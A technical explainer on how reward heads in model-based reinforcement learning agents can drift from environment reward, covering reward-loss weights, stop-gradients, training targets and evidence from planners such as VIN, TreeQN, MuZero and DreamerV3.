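# Keeping a reward head tied to environment reward: reward losses, stop-gradients and training phases

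## What a reward head is and how it can lose its meaning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot's surroundings. After each action, the environment returns a number, called the environment reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more of it over time. Some agents contain a reward head, which predicts this reward from the agent's internal summary of a situation. Designers usually include one to reduce the amount of real experience the agent needs, since an agent that can predict rewards can practise on predicted events as well as real ones.

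The reward head also interests people who want to know what an agent pursues, because its predictions are plain numbers in a known place. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) shows predicted frames of the Atari game Gopher, in which the player protects carrots from rodents, and marks the frames where the model predicts a positive reward, such as those where the player plugs a hole or kills an enemy. Without a reward head, an observer has to infer what the agent pursues from its behavior. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies that harder problem, in which a predictor sees only the agent's states and actions and must determine the reward behind them. A builder with a reward head can hope to read what the agent pursues directly from the head's output, and also to change it. Lowering that output for an unwanted outcome should make the agent stop seeking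 that outcome.

The hope depends on the head's output still representing environment reward, which the name "reward head" doesn't guarantee. A head is a small set of adjustable numbers, and its output matches environment reward only if training made it match and nothing later undid that.

### The parts of the agent, and one decision

A world model turns observations into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation, and predicts the next latent state for a given action. The reward head and the critic, or value head, both take the latent state as input. The critic estimates the total reward from that state onward, with later rewards counting for a little less than earlier ones. An actor maps the latent state to an action. Some agents add a planner, which simulates sequences of actions in the world model and compares them using the predictions of the reward head and the critic.

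Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it puts on a shelf. It is holding a parcel at a junction, where it can turn right to a shelf it can use at once or left into a room full of parcels and shelves. The world model encodes the camera image and predicts the latent state that follows each turn. For the right turn, the reward head outputs 1 and the critic estimates later rewards at 1. For the left turn, the reward head outputs 0 and the critic estimates later rewards at 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the planner scores the right turn at 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and the left turn at 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the robot goes left.

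The game-playing agent MuZero chooses actions using a tree search that adds imagined states one at a time, sums the predicted rewards along each path and adds the critic's estimate at the end (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020, *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Dreamer agents don't search. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) samples its action from the actor. Its reward head helps shape the actor during training but plays no part in choosing the action. An edit to the reward head can therefore change a planner's next choice, but it can't change an actor's choices until someone trains the actor again.

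### One training update

A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), a tutorial for a widely used training library, divides a training step into a forward pass, which computes a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Between the two passes, the training code computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the prediction was. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. An optimizer then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

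The smallest possible reward head has one parameter, which multiplies a one-number latent state. If the parameter is 0.4 and the latent state is 2, the head predicts a reward of 0.8. If the environment returned 1, a squared-error reward loss is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Its gradient with respect to the parameter is 2 × (0.8 − 1) × 2 = −0.8, so a step size of 0.1 raises the parameter to 0.48 and the prediction to 0.96. The loss also has a gradient with respect to the latent state, 2 × (0.8 − 1) × 0.4 = −0.16. Unless the builder blocks this gradient, the backward pass carries it into the world model that produced the latent state, so the reward loss adjusts the world model as well as the head.

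One intervention is the stop-gradient, which passes a value forward unchanged but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. In an example from the documentation of JAX, another such library, squaring 3 gives 9 with a gradient of 6. With a stop-gradient around the 3, the result is still 9 but the gradient is 0. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* has a longer example, in which a critic learns by moving its estimate for one state toward the reward received plus its own estimate for the next state. With a stop-gradient on this target, the update to the example's three parameters is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2). Without it, the gradient also flows through the target and the update becomes (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2), which moves the first parameter the wrong way.

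Unlike a stop-gradient, freezing holds a part's parameters fixed but still lets gradients pass back through it to any trainable parameters before it, as a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Backpropagation with requires_grad=False* explains. Some training schemes rely on this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an actor that learns from gradients running back through a whole imagined sequence, including the predicted rewards. A stop-gradient on those predictions would cut off part of the signal the actor learns from, while freezing the reward head would not. Freezing only the reward head is therefore a partial defence, because gradients passing through it can still change the world model behind it.

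In Dreamer, a full update starts from replay data, which are stored sequences of real observations, actions and rewards. The world model encodes them, the head predicts the reward at each step, and the reward loss compares each prediction with the reward the environment returned. Together with losses for reconstructing the observations and predicting the next latent state, the reward loss adjusts both the world model and the head. Then, starting from the replayed situations, the world model and the actor generate imagined rollouts, which are sequences of latent states produced without the environment, and the head's predictions replace real rewards. The critic learns to predict the total of these predicted rewards and the actor learns to increase it, each with its own loss and parameters.

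### Three routes to a meaningless head

Another loss can change the head's own parameters. This can happen in differentiable planners such as TreeQN, which are networks that compute a plan and learn from gradients passed back through that computation, whenever the loss is applied to the planner's final estimate. The planner scored the left turn at 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, but suppose experience shows that the true total is 3.6. A loss on the total does not separate an error in the reward from an error in the value. If both outputs can change, gradient descent raises both until the total fits, which leaves roughly 0.5 for the immediate reward and 3.45 for the value. The total is now correct and the robot has good reason to turn left, but the head predicts a reward of about 0.5 for a step on which the environment gives none.

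Another loss can also make the reward head's predictions wrong without changing the head, by changing the latent state it takes as input. Suppose the head has a single parameter, 0.5, and correctly maps a latent state of 2 to a reward of 1. If a critic loss then updates the world model so that the same situation produces a latent state of 3, the head predicts 1.5, even though its parameter has not changed. Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) avoids this problem by freezing the large shared network that computes the latent states while the policy and critic train on imagined rollouts. According to a footnote, anyone who keeps training that network must also keep applying the reward loss, along with the dynamics and policy prior losses, to preserve their functions. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) has no shared latent state to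 protect, because its reward model is a separate network that the actor's and critic's losses do not update.

Lastly, a reward head can lose its meaning without any gradient update, even when its parameters and the world model's stay fixed, because the policy takes the agent to new states. *XQCfD* (2026) calls neural network predictions outside their data distribution "undefined", and agents of this type routinely leave that distribution. In *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026), a reward predictor learns from a fixed dataset by squared error. Planning or policy training can then query it at arbitrary state-action pairs.

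Planning also favors action sequences whose reward the head overestimates. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) describes planning as trying many action sequences in the model and taking the one with the highest predicted reward. If twenty sequences all have a true reward of 1 and the head's errors scatter around zero, the planner will pick the one the head overestimates most.

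The head can receive unfamiliar inputs even in familiar situations. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) points out that world-model training uses latent states informed by the current observation, whereas imagination uses only predicted ones. Stop-gradients and freezing can keep other losses from affecting the head and the latent state, but they don't help the head predict reward in situations missing from its training data, such as when a delivery robot enters an unfamiliar loading dock.

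### Three levels of fidelity

Fidelity is agreement between the head's output and environment reward, and a claim of fidelity means little until it names the conditions.

The weakest claim about a reward head is that it reproduces the rewards stored in the replay data. This is easy to check because the builder already has both the predicted and the stored rewards. A stronger claim is that its predictions also match the environment's reward in situations outside that data, including those that a planner or a later policy will reach. Checking this means reaching those situations in the real environment and comparing the predicted rewards with the actual ones.

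A reward head has fidelity under editing when changing the head changes behaviour in the way one would expect. Accuracy alone does not guarantee this. Suppose the builder wants the delivery robot to stop pursuing parcels and sets the head's output to zero everywhere. The planner now scores right at 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and left at 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the robot still goes left to the room full of parcels, because the critic learned its value of 3 from the old rewards. This can happen even if the head was accurate in every situation before the edit. An agent that acts from its actor alone would respond even less.

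At all three levels the standard is the environment reward, which may not be what the designer wanted. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* notes that a reward that matches the true measure of a task is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and hard to learn from, so practitioners often substitute a denser one. If the robot's designers add a small reward for approaching a shelf, a perfectly faithful head will predict reward for approaching shelves, with or without a parcel. The designers can learn from such a head only what reward they wrote, which may differ from the one they intended.

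### Why a good score settles none of this

Most published experiments report the agent's score, which is the environment reward it collects. The score is not a reliable measure of the reward head's accuracy, because an agent can score well with a useless head, or badly with an accurate head and a weak actor.

Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero on eight tasks, from Atari games to Go on a small board, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0% and the full agent 100%. Agents that searched during training but took actions directly from the actor at evaluation reached a median of 90.3%, although search at evaluation mattered a good deal in Go and in Acrobot, a balancing task. An agent acting without search doesn't use reward predictions to choose actions, so overwriting its reward head with noise after training would not change its score.

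He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured this more directly in *What model does MuZero learn?*. They compared the sum of rewards that MuZero's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the sum that the environment gave. They trained 30 agents on each of the control tasks Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Under the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero for short sequences and grew with their length. In all three environments, it also grew as sequences became less likely under that policy.

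He and colleagues then replaced the actor's preferences with uniform ones and the critic's estimates with random rollouts in the model, so that the search relied only on predicted rewards. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Yet with the actor and critic, the planning agents had scored substantially better than the actor alone. They attribute part of that success to the actor, which steers the search toward actions where the model is more accurate. Their error measure does not isolate the reward head, since an accurate head can also produce a wrong sum when it is given a badly predicted latent state. The results do show that an agent can score well even when its reward predictions fail away from its usual trajectories.

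*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports a similar gap for rewards that a network learns from preferences. Earlier work mostly judged such a reward by the policy trained alongside it, which can miss rewards that fail to train a new policy from scratch. The original policy may never have visited the states where the reward was wrong, while a new one, starting elsewhere, can reach them. The paper recommends holding the learned reward fixed, training a new policy on it, and checking how that policy behaves.

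## Deciding whether and how strongly to supervise the head

A builder has to decide whether to give the head a reward loss and, if so, how large its weight η should be relative to the other losses. Recordings of an expert often contain observations and actions but no rewards, so a reward loss would have no target. Several well-known planners, by contrast, omit the loss deliberately. They contain a part labelled "reward" that learns only from the quality of the final plan or prediction, and their designers have examined what some of these parts learned.

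### Reward maps learned from actions

*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes the value iteration network, or VIN, which plans on a grid using value iteration. This textbook algorithm starts with a rough value for every state and repeatedly replaces each value with the highest available sum of a reward and the discounted value of the next state. Within the VIN, one network turns a picture of the surroundings into a reward map, with a number for each cell. A planning module then repeats the value update a fixed number of times, using small filters that combine each cell with its neighbours. A final layer uses the action scores at the agent's cell to select a move. Every step is differentiable, so a loss on the move can train the reward map.

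In the main experiments, that loss compared the network's move with an optimal planner's move and did not use observed reward. Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards and transitions inside the network therefore need not be the true ones, as long as the best plan under them is also a good plan in the real task.

This leaves even the scale and sign of the reward map undetermined. The delivery robot's planner scored the right turn at 1.9 and the left turn at 2.7. If every reward and value were ten times as large, the scores would be 19 and 27, and the robot would still go left. Rescaling would change a loss on action probabilities, but the VIN's trainable final layer can undo the rescaling. The planning module also multiplies the reward map by learned filters, so flipping the signs of both leaves every action score unchanged.

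Tamar and colleagues plotted the learned reward map for one sample grid. It was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. These values have the same signs and order as the environment's rewards in a version of the task that they trained by reinforcement learning: +1 at the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 otherwise. The match is encouraging, but it covers only one grid, and the plot doesn't compare predicted rewards with observed ones. The high success rates on unseen grids, from 99.6% on the smallest to 97% on the largest, measure the quality of the routes rather than the accuracy of the reward map.

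One experiment in "Value Iteration Networks" comes close to comparing a supervised map with an unsupervised one. On overhead images of Mars, a value iteration network (VIN) trained without obstacle labels reached the target 84.8% of the time. A planner using an obstacle map from a classifier trained on the true labels reached it 90.3% of the time. Direct supervision of the map went with somewhat better routes, although the labels marked obstacles rather than rewards, and the result is again a success rate.

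### When an accurate reward would make the plan worse

A footnote in the VIN paper gives a reason for caution about supervising the head. The network's transitions are the same in every cell, so it can't represent walls blocking movement. Tamar and colleagues remark that it still planned successful routes by shaping the reward to make up for this.

For example, suppose a wall stands between the delivery robot and a shelf, and going around it has a total value of 1.5. The planner treats the wall as passable and gives the wall cell an onward value of 3, so driving at the wall scores the wall's reward plus 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The robot goes around only if the wall's reward is below −1.2. If the environment gives a reward of −0.1 for a bump, a map that matched it exactly would score driving at the wall at 2.6, and the robot would drive into it. A reward loss would therefore make the robot perform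 worse by making the map more accurate. The reward needed to make the robot go around depends on the value of what lies behind the wall, not on the environment's penalty for hitting it.

Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, found that VINs often fail to learn large enough penalties. They trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and found that in 24.6% of states, at least one move into a wall scored as high as or higher than a legal move. They had reproduced the near-perfect results of the original experiments, but those used scattered obstacles, which are easier than mazes. Their check doesn't compare the reward map with environment reward, but it shows that a map can look sensible in one picture and still be too weak to rank legal moves above moves into walls in many states.

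They also list design features that make the map hard to interpret. It holds one reward per cell whatever the action, so it can't penalise a particular move between two cells. The VIN also uses separate learned filters for rewards and values, whereas ordinary value iteration uses the same transition probabilities for both. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) repeats the criticism that the VIN allows every action in every state.

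Their own planner, CALVIN, gives the walls a place of their own. It has a motion model, which predicts how far each action moves the agent, and an availability predictor, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each action in each state. Writing A for that availability and R_F for a learned reward for failing, the score of a move is

Q = (1 − A) × R_F + A × (expected reward + γ × expected next value)

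When A is 0, the value behind the wall no longer counts and only R_F remains. CALVIN also adds a "done" action, which the agent must take at the target to succeed. In fully visible mazes, CALVIN reached the target 99.0% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the VIN.

CALVIN has no reward loss, but it adds two other losses that use the same demonstrations. One trains the motion model to match the observed moves, and the other trains the availability predictor to match the expert's choices. In mazes that the agent had to explore, the full set of losses gave a success rate of 92.2%. The rate fell to 84.1% without the availability loss and to 8.3% without the motion loss. These results suggest that directly supervising a planner's parts can matter a lot for its performance, but they don't show whether this holds for the reward.

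Ishida and Henriques call CALVIN's rewards and values "fully interpretable". This is partly justified, since the reward now enters the calculation as in the textbook formulation, but that structure doesn't guarantee that the predicted reward matches the environment's. In their visualisations of mazes with hidden areas, CALVIN predicts a high reward for the "done" action both at the target and at unexplored cells. Some of this could be reasonable, since an unexplored cell may conceal the target. But they also observe that the network seems to have learned to give high rewards to one particular orientation at unexplored cells, from which high values then spread. The task as they describe it rewards stopping at the target, with nothing extra for facing a certain way. The most likely explanation is that training on expert routes put an exploration bonus into the reward output because that made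 the agent explore well. An auditor could read this map easily and still get the wrong idea of what the environment rewards.

Fewer learned parts would leave fewer places for such compensation. *Rover-IRL*, which infers rewards for robot path planning from demonstrations, uses a VIN in which only the reward network learns, so no trainable transition filter can rescale the reward map or flip its sign. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) trains a VIN to plan from given reward functions and then, as a separate step, uses gradient descent through that planner to find the reward that would produce an observed policy. Both arrangements tie the reward more closely to the behaviour, but neither can make it unique because, as Ishida and Henriques point out, many reward functions can explain the same trajectory.

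### Costs learned through a shortest-path solver

In *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization*, Vlastelica, Rolínek and Martius (2021) train a network on expert demonstrations to predict the cost of being in each cell at each future time step. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm then finds the lowest-cost route to the goal, and the training loss counts the places where that route differs from the expert's. In the ideal case, each cost is a constant minus the environment reward, or infinite where an obstacle blocks the way.

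A route changes in jumps as the costs change, so it has no useful ordinary gradient. The training method shifts the costs slightly according to the loss, runs the solver again and uses the difference between the two routes as the gradient. This trains behaviour well. In a maze game with procedurally generated levels, the policy solved close to 80% of unseen levels after training on 100 levels. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did not reach that rate after training on 1,000.

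The costs appear in one visualisation, from a game in which a fox must reach a jewel while avoiding moving boxes. High costs follow the boxes' future positions, so an observer can see where the policy expects the boxes to be, and Vlastelica and colleagues call the predictions "highly interpretable". But they add in a footnote that learning the exact costs is unnecessary, because only the optimal trajectories matter. The training method is consistent with this. When the solver's route already matches the expert's, the shifted costs give the same route again, so the difference is zero and the costs don't change.

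The method also has a margin, α. During training it adds α/2 to the costs on the expert's route and subtracts α/2 everywhere else, so the route's total cost must be lowest by a clear amount. Vlastelica and colleagues use this to make the policy robust to small errors. The gap in cost between safe and dangerous cells therefore depends partly on α. A builder could trust such a map to show where the danger is, but not to give the size of the penalty.

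### Internal rewards trained on returns

A builder who has observed rewards can train the planner on the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed a state. *The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2017) does this with a model designed to predict returns, not to choose actions. From an internal state, the model outputs the next internal state, a reward, a discount factor and a value. It repeats this for up to 16 steps, adds up the discounted rewards and the final value, and learns from the squared difference between that total and the return.

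Silver and colleagues describe the model as "fully abstract". A single internal step may carry a larger reward than any in the environment or take the agent to the end of a corridor. An auditor checking an internal reward might therefore find no environment step to compare it with.

The internal rewards were still useful. When Silver and colleagues fixed them at 0 and the discounts at 1, prediction errors rose substantially, both on random mazes and on a simulated game of pool. They also examined how the full version's predictions build up over its internal steps. Given a maze and a starting position, the Predictron had to mark the cells that a fixed policy would visit. Its estimates filled in the path from the start, often several moves per internal step. This looks like planning, and it emerged without any example of a policy moving through the maze. However, the plots show weighted value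 estimates, not the reward output.

Unlike a loss on actions, a loss on returns fixes the scale of the total, because returns have the same units as reward. It doesn't fix how that total is split between reward and value.

### What a given weight buys

The following calculation uses a one-step planner to illustrate how a reward loss determines that split. It is not a published result.

The planner predicts a total of r̂ + γv̂, where r̂ is the reward head's output, v̂ is the critic's and γ is the discount factor. The true reward is r and the true later value is v. Suppose the critic is too high by δ, so v̂ = v + δ, and training holds it fixed. The loss is the squared error of the total plus the weighted reward loss:

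L = (r̂ + γv̂ − r − γv)² + η(r̂ − r)²

Writing e for the head's error, r̂ − r, this becomes

L = (e + γδ)² + ηe²

The loss is lowest where its derivative, 2(e + γδ) + 2ηe, equals zero, which gives

e = −γδ / (1 + η)

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 1, the results are:

| Weight η | Error of the head | Error of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| 9 | −0.09 | 0.81 |

For the delivery robot's left turn, the true reward is 0 and the true later value is 3. If the critic outputs 4 and η is 0, the head settles at −0.9, and the total is −0.9 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.7, which is correct. But an auditor inspecting the head would wrongly conclude that the environment penalises the robot for entering a room full of parcels.

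A larger weight η shrinks the head's error but never removes it. Keeping the error below 0.05 in this example would require an η above 17. While the critic is wrong, only a stop-gradient that prevents the loss on the total from training the head brings the error to zero. The last column shows the drawback of both remedies: the less the head compensates for the critic's mistake, the more of that mistake appears in the total, which the planner uses to choose actions. A builder who picks η by the agent's score alone could therefore choose a weight too small to make the head's output a useful estimate of environment reward.

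If the critic can learn too, the loss at η = 0 doesn't determine how the prediction is split between the head and the critic. The result then depends on where training started, as when the robot's head came to predict about 0.5 for a step with no reward. With any positive η, however small, the loss reaches zero only when the head predicts the true reward and the critic predicts the true value.

Reaching the correct split may take a long time, though. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, gradient descent with small steps corrects a wrong split about 400 times more slowly than a wrong total. At η = 1, the slowest part of the error shrinks only about 8 times more slowly than the fastest. In a real agent the critic also keeps changing, since its targets usually include its own estimates for later states, and the head keeps adjusting to the critic's changing errors. Where one head serves many situations,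 the critic's overestimates in some and underestimates in others may partly cancel, but a critic that is too high everywhere will push the head down everywhere.

All of this assumes that the head can represent the true reward from the latent state it receives, and that the reward target is the plain number the environment returned.

### TreeQN's reward loss

Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues tried several values of η in *TreeQN and ATreeC* (2017). Their planner, TreeQN, replaces the last layers of DQN with a small tree search. DQN is a network that takes in a game's screen and outputs a score for each action.

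The tree starts from an encoding of the current observation. At each level, a transition function computes the next latent state for every possible action, using a layer shared by all actions and then a separate layer for each action. TreeQN rescales each latent state to length 1 before the next transition to keep its magnitude from growing or shrinking with depth. A two-layer reward head predicts the immediate reward for each action, and a linear value function estimates the return after that. The planner then works backwards from the deepest level, adding each reward to the discounted value below it and combining the branches with a softmax average, which gives most of the weight to the best branch and some to all the others. At intermediate levels, it also mixes in the value function's direct estimate. At depth 1, the score of an action is r̂ + γv̂, as in the worked example.

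Training compares the resulting scores with returns from real play. The targets add up to five observed rewards to an estimate of what comes after, from an older copy of the network, and the gradient passes back through the whole tree. On top of this, Farquhar and colleagues add a reward loss:

L = L_Q + η × Σ (predicted reward − observed reward)²

L_Q is the loss on the scores. The sum covers the branch of the tree for the actions the agent actually took, at every level where it has observed the reward.

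The reward loss sums over the tree's levels, so the same η gives it more weight in a deeper tree. For each five-step stretch of play, the total loss has five return terms at any depth, but it has five reward terms at depth 1, nine at depth 2 and twelve at depth 3. A value of η that suits one tree may not suit another, even if the rewards are the same size.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a loss that pulls each predicted latent state toward the encoding of the observation that followed. They varied the weights of this loss and the reward loss on the Atari game Seaquest. An intermediate value of η, the reward loss weight, improved the final score, but the latent state loss didn't help at any weight they tried. For all later experiments they set η to 1 and the latent state loss weight to 0.

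Their explanation is that TreeQN has to predict the reward anyway. The reward appears in both the planner's own estimate and the target, so the two losses mostly pull in the same direction, whereas a loss on latent states trains nothing that the target contains. In the worked example, even a very large η leaves the critic's error in the total, which is one possible reason why such a large value would not help further. If that example carries over to a tree of depth 1, the adopted weight would remove half of the error that a mistaken critic causes in the head.

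The sweep measured only the game score, on one game, so it can't confirm that figure. The wider results don't isolate the effect of the reward loss either. TreeQN beat the paper's version of DQN on eight of nine Atari games. On Seaquest, TreeQN with a tree of depth 1 scored 9,302, while DQN scored 3,465. A deeper version of DQN scored 3,575, but it lacked both reward prediction and the branching tree, so either could explain TreeQN's higher score.

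ATreeC turns the tree's scores into action probabilities and trains them with an actor-critic method, using the same auxiliary losses. On Seaquest, the depth-1 version scored 1,734, the same as the baseline without a tree. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration, because the policy became too certain too early, so the low score is not evidence against the reward head.

Farquhar and colleagues examined the trained trees. Sometimes the values matched an intuitive idea of good play, with better action sequences scoring above worse ones, but the agents often did not then take the actions on the highest-scoring branches. The researchers conclude that the trees have limited interpretability, because they found no effective way to ground the model strongly in the environment without losing performance.

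This is limited evidence against the reward head, because a branch's score combines predicted rewards, predicted latent states and values, and any of them could be at fault. An agent that plans again after every step may also have good reasons to change course. If the predicted rewards are at fault, the training set-up suggests that the fault is most likely on branches the agent didn't take. The softmax average sends the gradient of the return loss along every branch, but the reward loss applies only to the branch the agent took. On the other branches, the return loss can change the predicted rewards, and no observed reward constrains them except through the parameters that all branches share. An auditor would most want to trust these predictions, because they show what the agent expects from the actions it rejected. Raising η does little to improve them directly, but training on data with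 more varied actions would help.

Work in the same line since the 2017 experiment has kept the reward loss as a design option but has not settled how much it improves fidelity. *Differentiable Tree Search Network* (2024) compares its planner with simpler ones. One adds a predicted reward to the value of the next state and has no loss on the reward or the transitions, which is the case η = 0. Another trains the world model and the value function separately and includes a reward loss. These two planners differ in several other ways, so comparing their scores would not isolate the effect of η. The measurements of MuZero by He and colleagues bear more directly on the reward head, but they don't address how to choose a weight.

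A builder can fill this gap for a particular agent with little extra work. A sweep over η already produces a trained agent for each weight, and held-out replay data already contain the true rewards. Plotting the head's error on those data alongside the score would show whether the same weight is best for both. In the worked example, the best weights differ, since η = 0 gives the most accurate total but the least accurate head.

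## Choosing what the reward loss asks the head to predict

A larger weight η pulls the head's predictions closer to their target, whatever that target is. In the reward losses described so far, including TreeQN's, the target is the plain reward for a single step. That reward can be hard to predict, so some successful agents train the head on an easier target, and its outputs look like rewards but represent a different quantity.

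Suppose the delivery robot drives for two steps, shelves a parcel on the third and drives away for two more, so the environment rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The table shows what a perfectly trained head would output under four targets, with a discount factor of 0.9 for those that use one.

| Target | Output at steps 1 to 5 | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for this step | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | Step 3 earns 1 |
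| Discounted sum since step 1 | 0, 0, 0.81, 0.81, 0.81 | The sequence has earned 0.81 by step 3 and nothing since |
| Reward averaged over three steps | 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | A reward falls at or next to these steps |
| Rewards for this step and the next two | (0,0,1), (0,1,0), (1,0,0), (0,0,0), (0,0,0) | Step 3 earns 1, and the robot usually gets there from step 1 |

An auditor who read every row as per-step reward would conclude from the second row that the robot earns reward for driving away, and from the third that it earns reward for approaching the shelf.

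In the last row, only the first number in each bracket is a per-step reward. The other two are forecasts that depend on what the robot does next. If half the robots in the replay data turned away after step 1, the forecast that minimizes squared error for the reward at step 3 would be 0.5, even though shelving a parcel still earns 1. Dreamer 4 predicts eight steps at once, so its forecasts for later steps also depend on what the agent does next.

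### Adding rewards up

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns an Atari game from about two hours of play. The paper uses Pong to illustrate why it is difficult to predict the reward at each step. If the player's paddle stands still as the ball approaches, it is easy to tell that the player will lose the point, but very hard to tell on which step.

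EfficientZero's head predicts the discounted sum of rewards from the start of an imagined sequence, which Ye and colleagues call the value prefix:

value prefix after k steps = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ

MuZero's search adds up the predicted rewards along a path, so the planner needs only their sum. An LSTM, a network that carries memory from one step to the next, reads the imagined latent states in order and outputs a new prefix, the predicted sum of rewards so far, at each one.

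Subtracting each prefix from the next and undoing the discount recovers the per-step rewards. At step 3 of the example, this gives (0.81 − 0) / 0.9² = 1. The recovered rewards are accurate only if the head predicts the reward's timing correctly, which matters less for the sum. If the reward is equally likely to come at step 2, 3 or 4 given the head's input, the head would ideally output 0, 0.30, 0.57, 0.81, 0.81. The total is about right from step 4 onward, but the recovered reward is about 1/3 at each of steps 2, 3 and 4.

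Setting the head's output to zero at step 3 alone would not stop a planner from seeking the parcel reward, because a path that continues to step 5 still has a prefix of 0.81.

Ye and colleagues compared the two targets on 100,000 steps of Pong collected with a half-trained agent. They split the steps into training and validation sets and trained each kind of head on the same data. The per-step head had the lower training loss, but the value-prefix head had a much smaller validation loss when the model predicted five steps ahead. This is evidence about how accurately the heads predict reward, but it comes from one agent playing one game. The heads may also differ in more than their target, since the value-prefix head's LSTM reads the whole imagined sequence while MuZero's reward function takes one latent state and an action.

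They reported only scores from their wider test. Without the value prefix, the agent's mean score over 26 Atari games fell from 1.94 to 1.48 times the human level, and its median from 1.09 to 0.55.

Agents in the same family can have different reward targets, so an auditor can't infer the target from the family. The agent in *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps EfficientZero's target, a sum of rewards. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) builds on a successor, EfficientZero V2, and describes a predictor that estimates the reward at each step.

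### How a head gets a low loss by predicting zero

When rewards are rare, a head can also have a very low loss without predicting them. The example in the table below has 1,000 steps, one of which earns a reward of 1. A head detects a reward if it outputs more than half the reward's value at the step that earns it. Recall is the share of rewards the head detects, and precision is the share of its outputs above one half that fall on a rewarded step.

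| Head | Mean squared error | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 0 everywhere | 0.001 | 0% | none to count |
| Outputs 1, but one step late | 0.002 | 0% | 0% |
| Outputs 1 at the right step and at two wrong ones | 0.002 | 100% | 33% |

The head that always outputs zero has the lowest error and is exactly right on 99.9% of steps, but it is useless to a planner because it predicts no reward for shelving a parcel. A builder who tracks only the reward loss would choose it over the head that does predict that reward.

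In *DreamSmooth*, Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) found reward heads close to this extreme. They plotted DreamerV3's predicted rewards against the true ones during evaluation episodes in four environments: a robot arm at a desk, a robot hand turning a block, a wheel loader dumping rocks into a truck, and Crafter, a simple survival game that rewards achievements such as collecting water. The head missed many of the rare rewards. In the desk environment, it did not reliably detect when the second task was completed, and the agent got stuck after the first.

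Their proposed explanation, based on the table's top two rows, is that under squared error, predicting a reward one step early or late gives a higher loss than predicting no reward. This is true, but spreading the prediction across the possible steps can give a lower loss than either. If the head can narrow the reward down to three steps, predicting a third on each gives a loss of (1/3)² + (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.67, compared with 1 for predicting zero throughout and 2 for predicting the full reward on the wrong step. A well-trained head should therefore spread its prediction, though it may never learn to if it sees too few rewards. The predicted values become negligible only when very many steps look alike.

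To test the effect of having few examples of a rare reward, Lee and colleagues drew half of the training sequences from those that contained one. On the desk task, this improved the agent's performance, but less than their own method did. Enlarging the reward head made almost no difference. Both tests measured task performance rather than the head's accuracy.

### Predicting a number or a set of probabilities

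DreamerV3 trains its reward head by classification, so squared error also can't fully explain the missed rewards. The head assigns a probability to each of many reward bins, and the loss depends on how much probability it puts on the correct ones.

Rewards differ greatly in size between environments, so DreamerV3 first compresses them with a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + |x|)

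Symlog maps 0 to 0, 1 to 0.69 and 300 to 5.71. Two-hot coding then splits each target between the two nearest bins. With bins at 0.5 and 1.0, a target of 0.69 gets a weight of about 0.61 on the lower bin and 0.39 on the upper one. The weighted average of the two bins is 0.69, which the inverse function, symexp, turns back into a reward of 1.

Under squared error without compression, predicting zero for a reward of 300 produces 90,000 times the loss of predicting zero for a reward of 1, so a few large rewards can dominate training. Classification removes most of this imbalance. It also lets an auditor tell whether the head is predicting a certain reward of 0.33 or a one-in-three chance of 1, because the head gives different probabilities in the two cases. A squared-error head would output 0.33 in both.

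However, the single number decoded from those probabilities can be misleading. If the head gives equal probability to rewards of 0 and 300, the expected reward is 150, but a decoder that averages the compressed values before applying symexp outputs only about 16. An auditor should therefore read the probabilities, or at least check whether the decoder averages before or after applying symexp.

Classification can still push the head towards predicting zero. If one step in 1,000 earns a reward and the head can't tell which, it minimises its loss by assigning a 99.9% probability to no reward at every step. Lee and colleagues tried squared error and absolute error in place of two-hot classification on the desk task, again comparing task performance. Neither solved the problem, and absolute error made the agent much worse. A likely reason is that absolute error favours the median outcome, which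 is zero whenever a reward is less likely than not, so it discourages even a prediction between zero and the reward.

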